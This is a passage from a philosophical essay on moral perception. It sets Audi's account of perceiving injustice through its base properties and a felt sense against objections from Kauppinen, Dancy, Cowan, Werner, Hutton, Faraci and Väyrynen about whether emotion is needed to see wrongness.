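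Audi answers that the base properties do most of the causing. When you recognise your friend Rosaria at an airport, the cause is the colours and shapes by which you identify her, not the property of being Rosaria. In the same way, the unequal handout causes your sense of injustice, and you perceive the injustice by responding to the handout. Audi takes no stand on whether injustice has causal powers of its own. If moral properties turn out to be natural properties, he says, his theory is easier to defend. If they don't, they may still be like the property of having a shape. A ball rolls because it is spherical, and the more general property of having a shape seems to add nothing to the explanation, but we still accept that the ball has a shape.

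This answer works only if responding to the grounds of an injustice can count as perceiving the injustice. Audi argues that it can by comparing injustice with anger. Suppose a guest breaks a valuable platter, and the host turns red, puffs and screams. You see that the host is furious by seeing and hearing these signs. A good actor could produce the same display, but that doesn't show that we never see anger, just as lifelike shop-window dummies don't show that we never see live models. On his view, we can likewise see an injustice by seeing an unequal handout.

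Audi grants that the two cases differ in that the red face is an effect of the anger, whereas the unequal handout is the ground of the injustice. He thinks this should not matter, because perception is a way of getting information, and we can learn about something from what guarantees it as well as from its effects.

Kauppinen (2013), in a review of *Moral Perception*, thinks it does matter. An angry person's furrowed brow manifests the anger, and the happy arrangement of someone's face simply *is* a smile. But an injustice is not a hidden state that the handout expresses, and unless moral properties reduce to natural ones, it is not the same thing as the handout either. Kauppinen's counterexample is a brain scan. Your anger depends on what your brain is doing, yet I cannot see that you are angry by looking at a scan of your brain. A trained scientist might infer it, or might even respond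 to the scan correctly through skill alone, but neither would be perception. A reliable connection is not enough either, since "you can't see a ship by just seeing its wake."

The scan is a stronger objection to Audi's account than the ship. A wake is at some distance from the ship, but Audi says that base properties partly constitute a wrong, so seeing the base properties of the unjust handout is more like seeing part of the ship. We could object that the scan is only an image made by a machine, but a surgeon who looked directly at the active tissue would not see anger in it either. So it is possible to see what something depends on without seeing the thing itself. Kauppinen admits to being unsure what is missing in such cases. Audi's theory suggests that the surgeon's view of the tissue lacks a sense of anger, while your view of the handout includes a sense of injustice. If that is right,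 the theory needs the felt element.

Audi's comparison also assumes that we can see anger, which is open to some doubt. Cowan complains that Audi gives no reason to think that visual experience can represent anger. Fuerstein (2013), reviewing the same book, points out that whether we infer anger from faces is a question for psychology, which Audi hardly draws on. If we do infer it, the analogy supports Audi's opponents.

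### Representing wrongness without a map

Audi calls a representation "cartographic" when features of the experience correspond to features of the object, as marks on a map correspond to places. When you feel a box in the dark, for example, you can work out its size and shape from your sensations, and when you see a cup, you could draw it. He agrees that no experience maps wrongness. If the United Nations lays out food boxes symmetrically on the ground for equal distribution, you could sketch the boxes, but no part of the sketch would depict the justice of the arrangement. But he denies that all perception has to be cartographic, since nobody expects a pictorial experience from hearing a lie or feeling a stab in the back.

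The philosopher Terence Cuneo doubts that this is enough. When you see that a cup is black, the cup and its blackness present themselves to you, which explains why you have that experience. Cuneo sees a worrying difference between this and moral perception, where it is unclear what would present itself.

Audi replies that seeing a wrong should not be compared to seeing a cup, because a cup is a physical object that we can map. He prefers to compare it to seeing the delicacy of an ink drawing of a bird on a limb, which you do largely by seeing the lines, design and colouring in a certain way. Similarly, if someone violently stabs an old man in the back in a dimly lit parking lot, just as the man opens his car door, you see the wrong largely by seeing the stabbing. On Audi's account, the wrong presents itself *as* a violent stabbing of someone who posed no threat, and its full presentation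 combines this with the observer's shock or distress. Audi also thinks Cuneo is mistaken about the cup. You can see a black cup clearly while taking it for a short vase, so seeing it need not give you the impression *that* there is a black cup. Likewise, a wrong might be present in your experience before you think that anything wrong is happening.

Delicacy is a helpful comparison because nobody thinks it is an extra line in the drawing. But a drawing's delicacy depends only on how the drawing looks, while an act's wrongness depends on more than its appearance. In an earlier book that Monti discusses, Audi wrote that a perfect copy of a sculpture would be as beautiful as the original. Yet a perfect re-enactment of the stabbing by two actors would not be wrong at all. Audi could reply, as he does about anger, that good imitations do not stop us from seeing the real thing. That seems right,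 but it means that the observer of the real stabbing relies on the assumption that things are as they look, which the viewer of the drawing does not need.

Dancy's reply to Audi, *Moral Perception* (2010), raises a more basic difficulty. Suppose you see a brutal stabbing and feel outrage. You perceive the base properties, and your experience also has the felt character of outrage, but Dancy says that these "don't seem to generate a content of that sort", meaning a moral one. If you had a headache while you watched, it would not make your experience represent anything more about the stabbing, and it is unclear why outrage would.

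Audi says that the experience represents the wrongdoing by representing the properties that ground it, since these guarantee that a wrong is taking place. This can't be enough by itself, because the dog's experience also represents some of those properties, and Audi's account starts from the claim that the dog does not perceive the wrong. He also says that moral content need not be a proposition that the observer believes or could put into words. This removes one reason to doubt that the experience has moral content, but it does not explain where that content comes from.

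Audi's main answer is that the moral sense is integrated with the perception and "not merely added to" it. We can illustrate the difference with two cases. In the first, you watch the food queue just after hearing that a relative is ill. You feel distress and you see an unequal handout, but the two are unrelated. In the second, you are distressed because the smaller family got the larger box, and your distress would fade if you learned that they were collecting for a neighbour too. A headache is not sensitive to the facts in this way. So integration does differ from addition, and Dancy's wording overlooks the difference.

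It is less clear that the difference is enough to explain how we perceive injustice. Your distress at the handout might represent it only as bad luck for the other families. Dancy's objection is less of a problem for Döring because, on her view, indignation already represents its object as unjust, so adding it to a perception adds moral content. Audi can't say this about the felt sense in general without giving up the claim that it need not be emotional.

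### Does the theory depend on something other than perception?

Cowan wonders whether the account describes moral perception at all. As he reads it, an ordinary visual experience of boxes and families combines with a moral feeling to form a single moral experience, but only the non-moral part is perceptual. He thinks that in debates about whether we can literally see that something is a pine tree, philosophers would treat an account like this as a rival to the view that we can. Those who think we infer wrongness could even adopt it, since a rapid inference might also come with a feeling that blends into what we see.

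If the moral feeling is not a perception, we need a reason to trust it. According to Cowan, Audi answers in the book that people who adequately grasp a concept like wrongness are disposed to respond in the right way when they see the relevant base properties. Cowan suspects that grasping the concept means grasping moral truths, such as the truth that stabbing people is wrong, and that we know these truths *a priori* (by reason rather than experience). Moral perception would then give us knowledge only because we already had some moral knowledge from another source.

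In 2015 Audi replied that you can be sensitive to the features that make acts wrong without believing, or even understanding, the principle that connects those features to wrongness. A child who sees a stabbing may have good reason to think that the attacker is doing wrong before having any general belief about stabbings. The connection does not have to be a priori, or even certain, as long as the process leading to the perception is reliable enough. We recognise platters and trees by their colours and shapes, although these don't guarantee that an object is a platter or a tree.

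This is a good answer to the charge that each perceiver needs to know the principle. It also answers Cowan's further worry that if we learned the principle by inference from experience, perceptual moral knowledge would ultimately be inferential too, since on Audi's account the perceiver need not have learned the principle at all. But the child's reaction must then be reliable for some other reason, and Audi says little about that reason. Fuerstein notes that many people once shared racist and sexist judgements, and asks whether moral perception would have corrected or reinforced those preconceptions.

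Cowan also offers Audi a more robustly perceptual theory, on which the moral feeling may alter the visual experience itself, so that the handout comes to *look* unjust. This would be cognitive penetration. Cowan says that nothing in the book rules it out, but that Audi would need evidence that it happens. The resulting perception may also be only as trustworthy as the state that produced it. For example, if a man looks threatening to you because you are prejudiced, the way he looks does not give you a reason to think that he is a threat.

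Audi leaves this possibility open without relying on it. He distinguishes several ways in which knowledge can affect experience. If you believe that Mozart used melodic inversion in some of his piano works, you may listen for it and hear what you would otherwise have missed. If you know that a painting is by Leonardo, you may look more closely and see more, or you may be so preoccupied with his technique that you misjudge the painting. Beliefs can therefore improve perception or bias it, and Audi argues that they need not do either.

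These examples about attention show that beliefs can change how much you notice, but not that they can make a handout look unjust, which is what Cowan's suggestion requires. So Audi passes up the version of the theory on which the moral element would be most clearly perceptual. This has some advantage for him, because if an emotion had to alter your vision before you could see a wrong, the dependence claim would be true and emotion would not be optional. The drawback is that the theory relies on the felt sense of injustice to supply what ordinary seeing does not.

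### What Audi says about emotion

Audi has long treated emotion as part of moral experience. McGrath quotes a 1998 paper in which Audi calls moral emotion the candidate for moral experience that "may first come to mind". His example is seeing a lazy student copy from a conscientious classmate's exam paper. You feel indignant and are also aware of the act as breaking a moral rule.

In the 2015 paper, emotion can be part of a moral perception, cause it, result from it, or be absent. When the Good Samaritan sees the wounded man by the road, his pity may blend with seeing the man as wronged or seeing that he ought to help. Audi concedes that pity alone could have led the Samaritan to bandage the wounds, but he thinks the rest of the story suggests that the Samaritan perceived what was owed.

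Audi is much firmer about the felt element. He says a moral perception "is not 'neutral' for the perceiver", and has to involve more than seeing an unjust act while believing that it is unjust. He describes the appearance of wrongdoing as "normally valenced", meaning that it normally has a positive or negative character. So someone who watched the food queue and correctly judged the distribution unjust, but had no felt sense of the injustice, would not have perceived it.

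Audi keeps the same position in his later work. *Seeing, Knowing, and Doing* (2020) sets out a general theory of perception and knowledge that covers right and wrong as well as the physical world. *The phenomenology of moral intuition* (2022) compares moral perceptions with moral intuitions, which Audi thinks are often discriminative responses to experience that can justify beliefs much as sense perception does. He states his position most plainly in *Moral Perception and Singular Moral Judgment* (2023), a chapter of his book *Of Moral Conduct*, where he holds that someone can perceive a wrong without having any moral emotion. Emotion sometimes gives rise to the perception and sometimes results from it, but the perception still has a felt character of its own.

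The phrase "moral emotion" does not cover every feeling. An observer at the food queue who feels no indignation, guilt or compassion may still feel uneasy. Audi's 2023 claim would be true of this observer. It would also be true of an observer who felt nothing positive or negative at all, if such an observer could perceive the injustice.

### Is felt misfit a kind of affect?

If the sense that the larger box does not fit the smaller family is a negative feeling, Audi has described moral perception without full-blown emotion but not without affect. His wording suggests that this sense is often a feeling. The observer of the parking-lot stabbing feels shock or distress, the child who sees unequal treatment is disturbed by it, and elsewhere Audi describes the moral sense as disapproval or revulsion. Kauppinen quotes Audi's phrase "phenomenal sense of wrongdoing" and remarks, "This sounds a lot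 like a feeling." This readily suggests a simpler theory, on which you see the handout, feel something like indignation, and believe on that basis that the handout is wrong. Nobody denies that people have such feelings, so the simpler theory requires nothing that Audi does not already accept.

In the 2013 book, Audi gives reasons for keeping emotions separate from intuitions, and Kauppinen applies them to perceptions as well. One is that an intuition that takes the form of a belief can be true or false, unlike an emotion. Another is that an intuition need not motivate you to do anything, as when you find it intuitive that an argument is valid. Kauppinen answers that an emotion could still be an *appearance* of wrongness, which is different from a belief, and that we can't draw conclusions about moral cases from an unemotional intuition about logic. Both answers seem correct. *Affectivism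 about intuitions* goes further and contends that all intuitions are emotional experiences, including the intuition that there is exactly one line between any two points. If so, Audi could not even use logic as an example of an unemotional sense that something fits. But this thesis is controversial, and Audi's critics don't need it.

However, a state can be phenomenal without being affective. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Phenomenology* (2021) cites Susanna Siegel's example of someone who has learned to recognise pine trees. Walking through the forest, this person now has a "feeling of familiarity" that was missing before. That feeling need not be pleasant or unpleasant. Perhaps the misfit between the box and the family is felt in the same way.

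The difficulty is that familiarity is neither positive nor negative, whereas Audi says that the appearance of wrongdoing normally is one or the other. A defender could reply that this might mean either that the *feeling* is negative or that it is a feeling of something *as* negative. A proofreader who spots a misspelling is aware of it as a mistake, and so as something negative, but may feel good about spotting it if each mistake earns a bonus. Similarly, an inspector who has long suspected the food distributor of favouritism might be delighted to catch sight of the larger box and still see that it does not fit. The critic can say that the inspector also feels a twinge of disapproval beneath the delight. But the inspector may not report such a twinge, and it is not obvious why we should believe in it unless we already think that every sense of misfit is affective.

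Removing the negative feeling creates a new problem, however. If one family gets a green box and all the others get brown ones, the green box also fails to fit the pattern, but nothing about it is unjust. An unemotional sense of misfit might be only a sense that something is out of place, so the account must explain what would make it a sense of *injustice*. A negative feeling about how the distributor is treating people could easily explain the difference, but it would bring affect back in.

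Audi's account could support a different answer. He describes a toddler who is upset when a babysitter slaps a sibling into tears, but not in the same way when a stubbed toe causes just as much pain and crying. He calls this a "discriminative distress", and suggests that it can come to represent wrongdoing because it picks out one kind of event and not the other. An unemotional sense of misfit could represent injustice in the same way. It would be a sense of injustice if it responded to unequal treatment of equal need, ignored the colour of the boxes, and inclined the observer to think that the distributor was acting wrongly. On this proposal, the sense of misfit is moral because of what it responds to and what it leads to, whether or not it is unpleasant. But the toddler is distressed, and Audi does not describe an observer who makes the same discrimination with no distress at all.

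*Evaluative Perception as Response Dependent Representation* takes a position in between. Experts can tell male from female newly hatched chicks without being conscious of the cues they use, and people hear words in speech without being conscious of the exact sounds. Such cases support the idea that perception can represent more than sensory properties. But on this view they are not enough to show that we perceive value, because representing something as bad also requires responding to it in certain ways. McGrath likewise suggests that moral experiences may be perceptual states "with an affective assist". Either view would explain why Audi insists that moral perception is never neutral, but would also make it harder for him to say that the response can lack any positive or negative feeling.

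On the terms set out earlier, Audi's theory is clearly incompatible with the identity claim and the dependence claim, because on his account a faint unease at the larger box can be enough to perceive the injustice, and that unease is not an emotion like indignation. His theory is a much weaker challenge to the broader claim that all perception of value involves *affect*. To refute that claim, Audi would need an observer who has a felt sense of the injustice but no trace of aversion to it. Even a machine that sorted just from unjust handouts perfectly would not be an example unless it had that felt sense. His phrase "normally valenced" allows for such an exception, but none of his examples is clearly one. He calls the sense of misfit in the medicine case "felt unfittingness" and does not say whether it feels bad.

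## Whether training puts moral properties into perception or only speeds up judgement

Audi needs a felt sense of injustice because his theory does not require the unequal handout to *look* unjust. Other philosophers think it can look unjust, because wrongness can be part of the content of a trained observer's visual experience, as being a pine tree may be part of a forester's. Preston Werner (not the Richard Werner who invented Fred) calls this contentful moral perception in *How Naive Is Contentful Moral Perception?* (2023). In *Attentional Moral Perception*, Vance and Werner discuss the weaker idea that a good observer is sensitive to the morally relevant features of a scene.

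The view that training puts moral properties into perception seems to allow for moral perception without emotion. A forester can see that a tree is a pine without feeling anything about it, and perhaps an experienced observer can see cruelty just as calmly. But the best-known argument for contentful moral perception relies on an emotional difference between people, and critics think that moral training only makes us judge faster.

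### The argument from contrast

We can't find out what an experience represents just by asking people what they see, because people also say they "see" that an argument is invalid. Susanna Siegel's method of phenomenal contrast is to compare two experiences that should feel different even though the basic sights or sounds are the same, and then look for the best explanation of the difference.

In Hutton's example, you listen to a recording that sounds like a jumble of whistles. Then you hear the original recording, a spoken sentence that a computer turned into the whistles. When you play the whistles again, you hear words. The sound has not changed, so a natural explanation is that your hearing now represents the whistles as words.

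Werner applies the method to morality in *Moral perception and the contents of experience* (2016), by comparing ordinary people with people who, like Barney, lack emotional empathy. Reiland (2021), in *On Experiencing Moral Properties*, calls the ordinary observer Norma and the other one Pathos, and has both of them watch the hoodlums burn the cat. In outline, the argument goes like this:

1. Norma's overall experience feels different from Pathos's.
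2. The best explanation is that their *perceptual* experiences feel different.
3. If their perceptual experiences feel different, they represent different properties.
4. Norma and Pathos see the same non-moral properties, so the difference is that Norma's perceptual experience represents the act as wrong.

Your overall experience is everything you are undergoing at a given moment, and perception is only part of it. If strange noises in a dark forest frighten you, your fear is part of your overall experience, but you don't hear it. So the second step needs an argument, and Werner gives one by ruling out other explanations. Norma judges that the act is wrong, but Pathos could have learned to judge the same thing on principle, and their experiences would still differ. Norma wants the cat's suffering to end, but Pathos could have learned to want that too, for some practical reason. Werner also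 denies that the difference lies in an intuition.

Reiland replies that Werner has missed the simplest explanation of the contrast, which is that Norma feels empathy and Pathos does not. That difference is built into the case, and empathy already feels like something. Werner denies that the contrast is a matter of raw feeling, because affect is directed at things in the world. But Norma's empathy can be directed at the cat without being part of what she *sees*. Reiland's objection therefore seems right, and the second step fails.

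Even if the argument worked, it would be awkward for defenders of emotion-free perception to use, because it assumes that Pathos does not see the badness of the act. If people can see wrongness without feeling anything, Pathos may see it as clearly as Norma does and merely not be upset by it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this objection to Werner, and adds that Pathos may lack the moral concepts needed for a fair comparison.

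Werner would accept the link with emotion. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics interview *Perceiving Morality with Preston Werner*, he says that we can literally see and hear badness, but "only because we have emotional attunement that affects our perceptual processing". He compares how badness looks to how danger feels when you are afraid.

### A contrast pair without emotion

A better pair for the emotion-free view would be two observers with the same feelings, or none, who see the same non-moral features but still have different experiences. We can get close to this by varying training instead of empathy. Suppose two bored inspectors, one new and one with twenty years' service, are watching Audi's food queue. The new inspector counts the people in each family, compares the boxes and works out that the distribution is unjust. The veteran is struck by the injustice at once. Being struck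 by the injustice feels different from working it out, though neither inspector is having an emotion.

One difficulty is that training changes what people look at. If the veteran glances at family sizes while the new inspector reads the labels on the boxes, they see different non-moral features, and that could explain the contrast. Even if we stipulate that they look at the same things in the same order, the remaining difference may only be that the new inspector goes through steps in thought that the veteran does not. We would expect that difference if the veteran had become very quick at judging.

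Väyrynen (2017) points out in *Doubts about Moral Perception* that the two observers would be too dissimilar for the contrast to test anything if the novice had no idea that the distribution is unjust. Only one of them would have a moral thought or perception, so every theory would predict a difference. The ideal test would compare one person's experiences of the same act on two occasions, but Väyrynen and Werner agree that clean examples of this are hard to find.

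We can describe a contrast pair that doesn't involve emotion, but the two observers differ in how immediate their verdicts are. To conclude from this difference that perception has moral content, we would need to know more about what training does.

### Beliefs and emotions that change what we see

One possible mechanism is cognitive penetration, in which the whistles turn into words because your auditory system uses your memory of the sentence when it processes the sound. This counts as penetration only if the memory affects the processing directly, and not just by making you turn your head or listen to a different part of the recording. In the moral case, the penetrating state could be a belief or an emotion.

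Hutton's main example is George Orwell's essay "A Hanging". A condemned man steps aside to avoid a puddle on his way to the gallows, and Orwell writes that he saw "the unspeakable wrongness" of cutting a life short. Emotion would not be needed to explain this if Orwell already believed that cutting a life short was wrong, since that belief could have made the hanging look wrong to him. Hutton doubts that he had the belief beforehand, because Orwell says he had never realised until that moment what it means to destroy a healthy man.

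Hutton also thinks that perceptions shaped by moral beliefs cannot be what first justifies our moral beliefs. For example, Julia might conclude by faulty reasoning that homosexuality is wrong. When she then sees two men kiss, her belief makes the kiss look wrong to her, and she comes to believe that this particular kiss is wrong. Her new belief is no better justified than the old one, because the moral part of what she saw came from the old belief. If her original belief had been justified, her perception might have passed that justification on to the new belief, but it could not have created any.

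Both points leave open the possibility that beliefs sometimes make acts look wrong. We already believe that most everyday wrongs, like queue-jumping, are wrong, so we can recognise them without any new realisation. If the veteran inspector's beliefs about fair shares make the larger box look unjust, this is moral perception, and it requires no emotion at the time. But the inspector must already have justified moral beliefs from some other source, so this kind of perception cannot explain how anyone first acquires moral knowledge.

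Hutton himself proposes that emotions penetrate perception. Orwell sees that he and his companions are about to end a man's life, and he feels a stab of guilt. His guilt affects his vision so that what they are doing looks wrong to him, and he believes what he sees. Guilt can conflict with a person's moral beliefs, which would explain how Orwell learned something new.

Emotions can also be misguided. Katherine accepts no principle against homosexuality, but she is outraged when she sees a gay couple kiss, and her outrage makes the kiss look wrong. Hutton agrees that she is no more justified than Julia. Robert Cowan and Väyrynen take cases like this to show that emotion is no better a starting point than belief. Hutton disagrees, arguing that an emotion can be justified without resting on a justified moral belief. Following Deonna and Teroni, Hutton holds that outrage at a remark is justified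 if the features you heard it as having would make it wrongful. Responding this way takes non-moral information and good emotional habits. A child can acquire such habits by being brought up well, so the justification need not depend on prior moral beliefs.

Cowan also worries that if Orwell's guilt is justified, it seems to support his belief without any help from a changed perception. Hutton answers that the guilt might need to be justified for the perception to support the belief, yet be unable to support the belief by itself. Suppose guilt is an attitude of taking something as wrong, and wrongness is not part of its content. Suppose also that only a state with wrongness in its content can justify a belief about wrongness. Orwell would then be justified only once his visual system had turned the attitude into something he sees. This answer is consistent, but both assumptions are disputed.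 Someone who thinks, as Döring does, that indignation already presents its object as unjust will see no need for the extra perception.

The dependence claim would be true if emotion-enriched perception were the only kind of moral perception, but Hutton does not argue that it is, and the examples of Orwell and Tolstoy are about people whose moral outlook changed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the psychological evidence for penetration with more doubt than Hutton does, because critics have found poor methods and effects of attention in some of the experiments.

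### Learning to see

Perceptual learning is a slower process, in which practice changes the perceptual system itself. Werner expects that a child who grows up around cats and other animals will see that the cats belong together, even if nobody teaches the child the word "cat". Once the perceptual system has learned to group things in this way, it can do so without the influence of a belief or an emotion each time. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites neuroscientific research, discussed by Kevin Connolly, which finds that such learning changes the perceptual system. If new beliefs were penetrating perception instead, the changes should have appeared elsewhere in the brain.

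This is the most promising mechanism for moral perception without emotion, because it would let the veteran see injustice without feeling anything at the time. But Reiland argues that it can't work for moral properties. We learn to recognise pines by looking at examples and storing a typical look in memory, but wrong acts have no typical look. Burning a cat, cheating on a spouse and committing corporate fraud have nothing visual in common. The same is true of narrower moral properties such as cruelty. A medieval torturer and a lover who flirts with someone else in front of you to hurt you are both cruel, but the two scenes look nothing alike.

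Reiland thinks wrongness is more like the meaning of a word. "Ophthalmologist" and "eye doctor" sound different, so we can't learn to hear their shared meaning by storing a typical sound. If we hear meanings at all, it is because our knowledge of the language affects our hearing. Reiland concludes that if wrongness ever gets into perception, an emotion or a judgement must put it there.

Justin McBrayer replies that dangerous things have no common look either. Rattlesnakes and loaded guns look very different, but we seem able to see that both are dangerous. This reply helps only if we see danger rather than infer it. A more modest reply is that the observer could learn one type of wrong at a time. The inspector might learn what an unequal handout looks like, and a playground supervisor might learn what a shove looks like. Neither could see corporate fraud, but Audi already allows that some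 wrongs can't be perceived.

Still, something has to teach the inspector's visual system that an unequal handout is *unjust* and not merely unequal. A teacher supplies the label for pines. For chairs, Werner describes a feedback loop in which the world confirms some of our perceptions and undermines others. If you mistake something for a chair, you find out when you sit on it. What would correct a mistaken perception of injustice is less clear. In a passage Faraci quotes in *Moral Perception and the Reliability Challenge*, Werner suggests that the perceptual system may draw on the affective system, which represents things as attractive or aversive, or may have evolved to represent things this way by itself.

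If the inspector learned from feelings of aversion, the inspector must have had such feelings in the past but needs no emotion during the inspection. That would fit the developmental claim and contradict the dependence claim. If the inspector learned from other people's labels, even past feelings might be unnecessary. A child who felt nothing could be shown many unequal handouts and told each time that they were unfair. But the child's perceptions would then be only as good as the labels, and the adults who supplied them may have relied on their own emotions.

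A mixed view is that beliefs gradually reshape the perceptual system until it can represent new kinds of things. Burnston (2021) objects that this view requires people to have beliefs about a category before they can learn to perceive it. Moral perception would then again require prior moral beliefs.

### Whether we need to know a moral principle first

David Faraci argued in 2015 that moral perception always depends on moral knowledge that does not come from perception. Someone who sees the cat-burning as wrong would also see a perfect fake as wrong, even if the cat were animatronic and the fire holographic. The appearance of wrongness must therefore arise from the non-moral features that the real act and the fake share. Faraci thinks such an experience can give you knowledge only if you already know that these features make an act wrong.

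People can learn from experience that a certain smell in the air means rain, because they can smell the air and see the rain separately and then notice that the two go together. You can't learn which features make an act wrong in this way, because you never come across wrongness separately from those features. Each earlier experience of wrongness would have depended on some further principle, and the series has to end in a principle you know in some other way.

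Werner replies in *Moral Perception without (Prior) Moral Knowledge* (2018) that "background knowledge" can mean two things. It can mean beliefs that the perceiver holds, which perception does not generally require. Werner can tell a piano from an acoustic guitar by ear without being able to say which qualities of tone and timbre make the difference. It can also mean only that the perceptual system contains information which takes it reliably from certain sounds to "piano". Perception does require this information, but the system could have acquired it through perception.

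Faraci now accepts that moral perception might work like this, but asks why we should expect the perceptual system to be reliable about wrongness. Suppose Sam has an intuition that burning cats is wrong and infers that a particular act of cat-burning is wrong. Diane has no such belief, but her visual system, trained by the same culture as Sam, makes the same transition for her. If Sam lacks knowledge because he got his intuition only from his culture, then Diane lacks knowledge too, even though her transition is perceptual. Faraci adds that Werner's appeal to affect may make matters worse, since philosophers often cite the emotional origins of moral reactions as a reason to distrust them.

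Werner has shown that an observer who can't state any principle might be perceiving moral properties, which makes trained moral perception more plausible. But if the affective system supplies the information, perception on Werner's account depends on prior feeling instead of prior moral knowledge.

### The physicist and the wine tasters

Väyrynen offers a different explanation of what training does. Väyrynen grants, for the sake of argument, that vision can represent pine trees and that beliefs and emotions can change what we see. Väyrynen also accepts that a wrong act can immediately strike us as wrong, and that our sense of its wrongness can blend seamlessly with what we see. Väyrynen and the perceptualist disagree about whether the wrongness is represented in the perceptual part of the overall experience or in another part.

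Väyrynen's version of the contrast pair is more carefully matched than the one with Pathos. Norma watches the cat being burned and is struck by how bad it is. Alex lacks emotional empathy, but he can tell from the cat's cries and movements that it is in distress, and he knows and can apply moral norms. He has to figure out that the act is bad, but he does, so both of them represent it as bad.

A perceptualist can point out that Norma's experience tracks badness fairly reliably, that she would not easily have it if nothing bad were happening, and that it leads her spontaneously to form moral beliefs. Väyrynen compares her with Marie, a trained physicist who looks into a cloud chamber and "sees" that a proton is going by. Marie's experience is related to protons in the same ways. She does not need to figure anything out, and she may feel a conviction that an untrained person would lack. Yet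 these facts are no compelling reason to think that her visual experience represents a proton, because she may see only a vapour trail and judge from trained habit that a proton is going by.

On Väyrynen's account, something similar happens to Norma. She believes that causing needless suffering is wrong, and this belief, together with what she sees, leads her to represent the act as bad. The transition is a habitual, implicit inference or something very like one. She may not notice making it or be able to state its premises. Her moral beliefs have also helped to shape her emotional dispositions, so she feels revulsion as she represents the act as bad, which is why she seems to see its badness.

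Väyrynen's example of two wine tasters suggests that trained perception may differ little from trained judgement. Greg, an experienced wine maker, says that he tastes various qualities in a wine and uses them to decide whether it is fine. Michael, a connoisseur, says that he can taste the fineness too. Väyrynen sees no reason to think that Michael can detect anything that Greg can't. Greg sometimes reaches a verdict at once, and Michael sometimes has to think. They seem to differ only in how quickly they usually reach a verdict and how closely it blends with their enjoyment. If so, it would be strange to say that Michael tastes fineness but Greg doesn't. The two inspectors at the food queue are in much the same position.

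Väyrynen also argues that trained judgement explains more cases than perception does. A street child's poverty can strike us as bad whether we see the child or a photograph. Other wrongs strike us in a similar way when we imagine them or hear them described. It is simpler to suppose that we use the same ability each time than that we have a special one for things in front of us. Hutton drew a similar conclusion from the case of Wilma, who changed her mind by reading a novel, but Hutton took the common element to be emotion.

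Moral perception would also be more complicated than seeing pines. Seeing soldiers shoot peaceful protesters as unjust involves seeing the victims as people peacefully criticising their government, which is already a high-level property. Vision would therefore need to be enriched twice, once to represent the protest and again to represent the injustice, whereas seeing a pine needs only one enrichment.

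### Replies to Väyrynen

One reply is that moral appearances can persist despite contrary beliefs, as the Müller-Lyer illusion does. A convinced utilitarian who thought that burning the cat was justified might be unable to stop seeing it as wrong. If Norma's verdict came from her beliefs, one might expect it to disappear when they changed.

Väyrynen answers that habits and emotions can also outlast beliefs. Some people are still disgusted by affection between gay men long after deciding that there is nothing wrong with it. We also check moral appearances differently from visual ones. If you suspect that a barn is only a facade, you look at it from the side. To check whether an act only seems wrong, you usually try to imagine it from someone else's point of view or ask whether you have overlooked a relevant consideration, which is how people check their reasoning.

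This is good evidence about the moral step, although observation is also part of the checking. You might look again to see whether the knife was a stage prop. But once you are sure what happened, looking harder at the stabbing will not show whether it was justified.

Väyrynen's answer relies partly on emotion, since both the utilitarian and the disgusted person have strong feelings that sustain the appearance. It would be harder to explain why an act still looked wrong to an observer who had given up the relevant moral belief and felt nothing. Habit might account for some of this. People who move to a country where cars drive on the other side of the road often keep looking the wrong way before crossing. But they can correct themselves by paying attention, whereas attention does not make the Müller-Lyer lines look equal. If an unemotional appearance of wrongness survived both careful attention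 and a change of belief, it would be real evidence for moral perception.

Audi can reply differently, because he distinguishes processing information from inferring, which requires premises. Norma's history may affect how she responds to the cat without giving her any premises. Väyrynen uses "inference" broadly, to include cases in which a person is unaware of inferring and perhaps even of accepting the premises, but it is still something the person does, not something that happens in the visual system. It is hard to say what makes such a transition something the person does. Väyrynen also allows that it may be more like recognising a pattern one can't describe, which is close to what Audi would call non-inferential.

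Audi's distinction is therefore a good reason to doubt that Norma infers, but it does not show that she perceives. Marie might recognise the passing proton without using any premises, and the proton could still be missing from her visual experience. Väyrynen notes that Audi holds only that we perceive moral properties by perceiving the features that ground them, not that moral properties are part of perceptual content in the disputed sense. Väyrynen and Audi may therefore agree about what Norma's visual experience represents but disagree about whether her response to it should be called perception.

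Perceptualists can also ask whether Väyrynen's argument would also show that the forester sees only bark and needles, and judges from habit that the tree is a pine. Cowan raised a similar worry with Väyrynen, who answered that each property needs separate consideration and that one apparent difference is how emotions are involved in the moral case. But this difference disappears if the observer is unemotional. Anyone who thinks the forester sees pines must then find some other reason to deny that the bored veteran sees injustice.

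People's ability to recognise injustice from a description doesn't show that they never see it, just as a forester's ability to recognise a pine from a description doesn't show that foresters never see pines. Reiland's point that wrong acts lack a typical look is a stronger objection to moral perception, though it has less force against an observer who has learned only one narrow type of wrong. It also seems that moral perception would have to build on other high-level perceptions, which makes it more complicated but not impossible. The case for trained judgement therefore rests largely on its simplicity. Väyrynen's theory is simpler, and nobody has yet produced an unemotional example that it fails to explain.

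### If the trained observer only judges

Orwell's case is the hardest for Väyrynen's account and the best for Hutton's. If moral verdicts come from background moral beliefs, it is hard to see how watching a hanging could teach Orwell something that went against his. Väyrynen could say that the emotion came first, or that Orwell had other beliefs that supported the new verdict, as Sturgeon suggested about people like Fred. For everyday wrongs, Väyrynen's account is more convincing than Hutton's. The veteran already believes that equal needs call for equal shares, and practised judgement explains the quick verdict without emotion or moral content in vision.

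On this explanation, the veteran does not perceive the injustice but may still know about it. Alex feels nothing when he works out that burning the cat is bad, and with enough practice he might judge such cases as quickly as Marie identifies protons. Whether he then has knowledge depends on how well justified his background beliefs are. They might rest on reason alone, on what other people have told him, or, as Milona would argue, ultimately on somebody's emotions. An expert like Alex would show that people can make excellent moral judgements without emotion, but he would not refute the identity claim or the dependence claim, because both are about perception.

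The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a further possibility, from works McGrath published in 2018 and 2019. Training might tune the perceptual system to morally important signs, such as the whimper of a kicked dog, so that perceiving them reliably leads to true moral beliefs. The observer's experience would represent the kick and the whimper but not the wrongness. The observer could still know that the kick was wrong, because perception would justify that belief without an inference from a moral principle. Nothing in this description requires the observer to have an emotion.

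## Whether value is grasped before emotion responds to it

Nadia and Ben give identical answers on a multiple-choice test, but their teacher gives Ben an A and Nadia a C. When Nadia compares the papers, she becomes indignant. If Döring is right, her indignation itself presents the grade to her as unfair, and she need not have been aware of the unfairness before. Some philosophers object that indignation is a reaction, and that Nadia can't react to something she hasn't noticed. If they are right, people are aware of value before they have any emotion about it, and emotion can't be our only access to value.

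How much this argument proves depends on whether Nadia must first notice only the answers and the grades, or the unfairness as well.

### Cognitive bases
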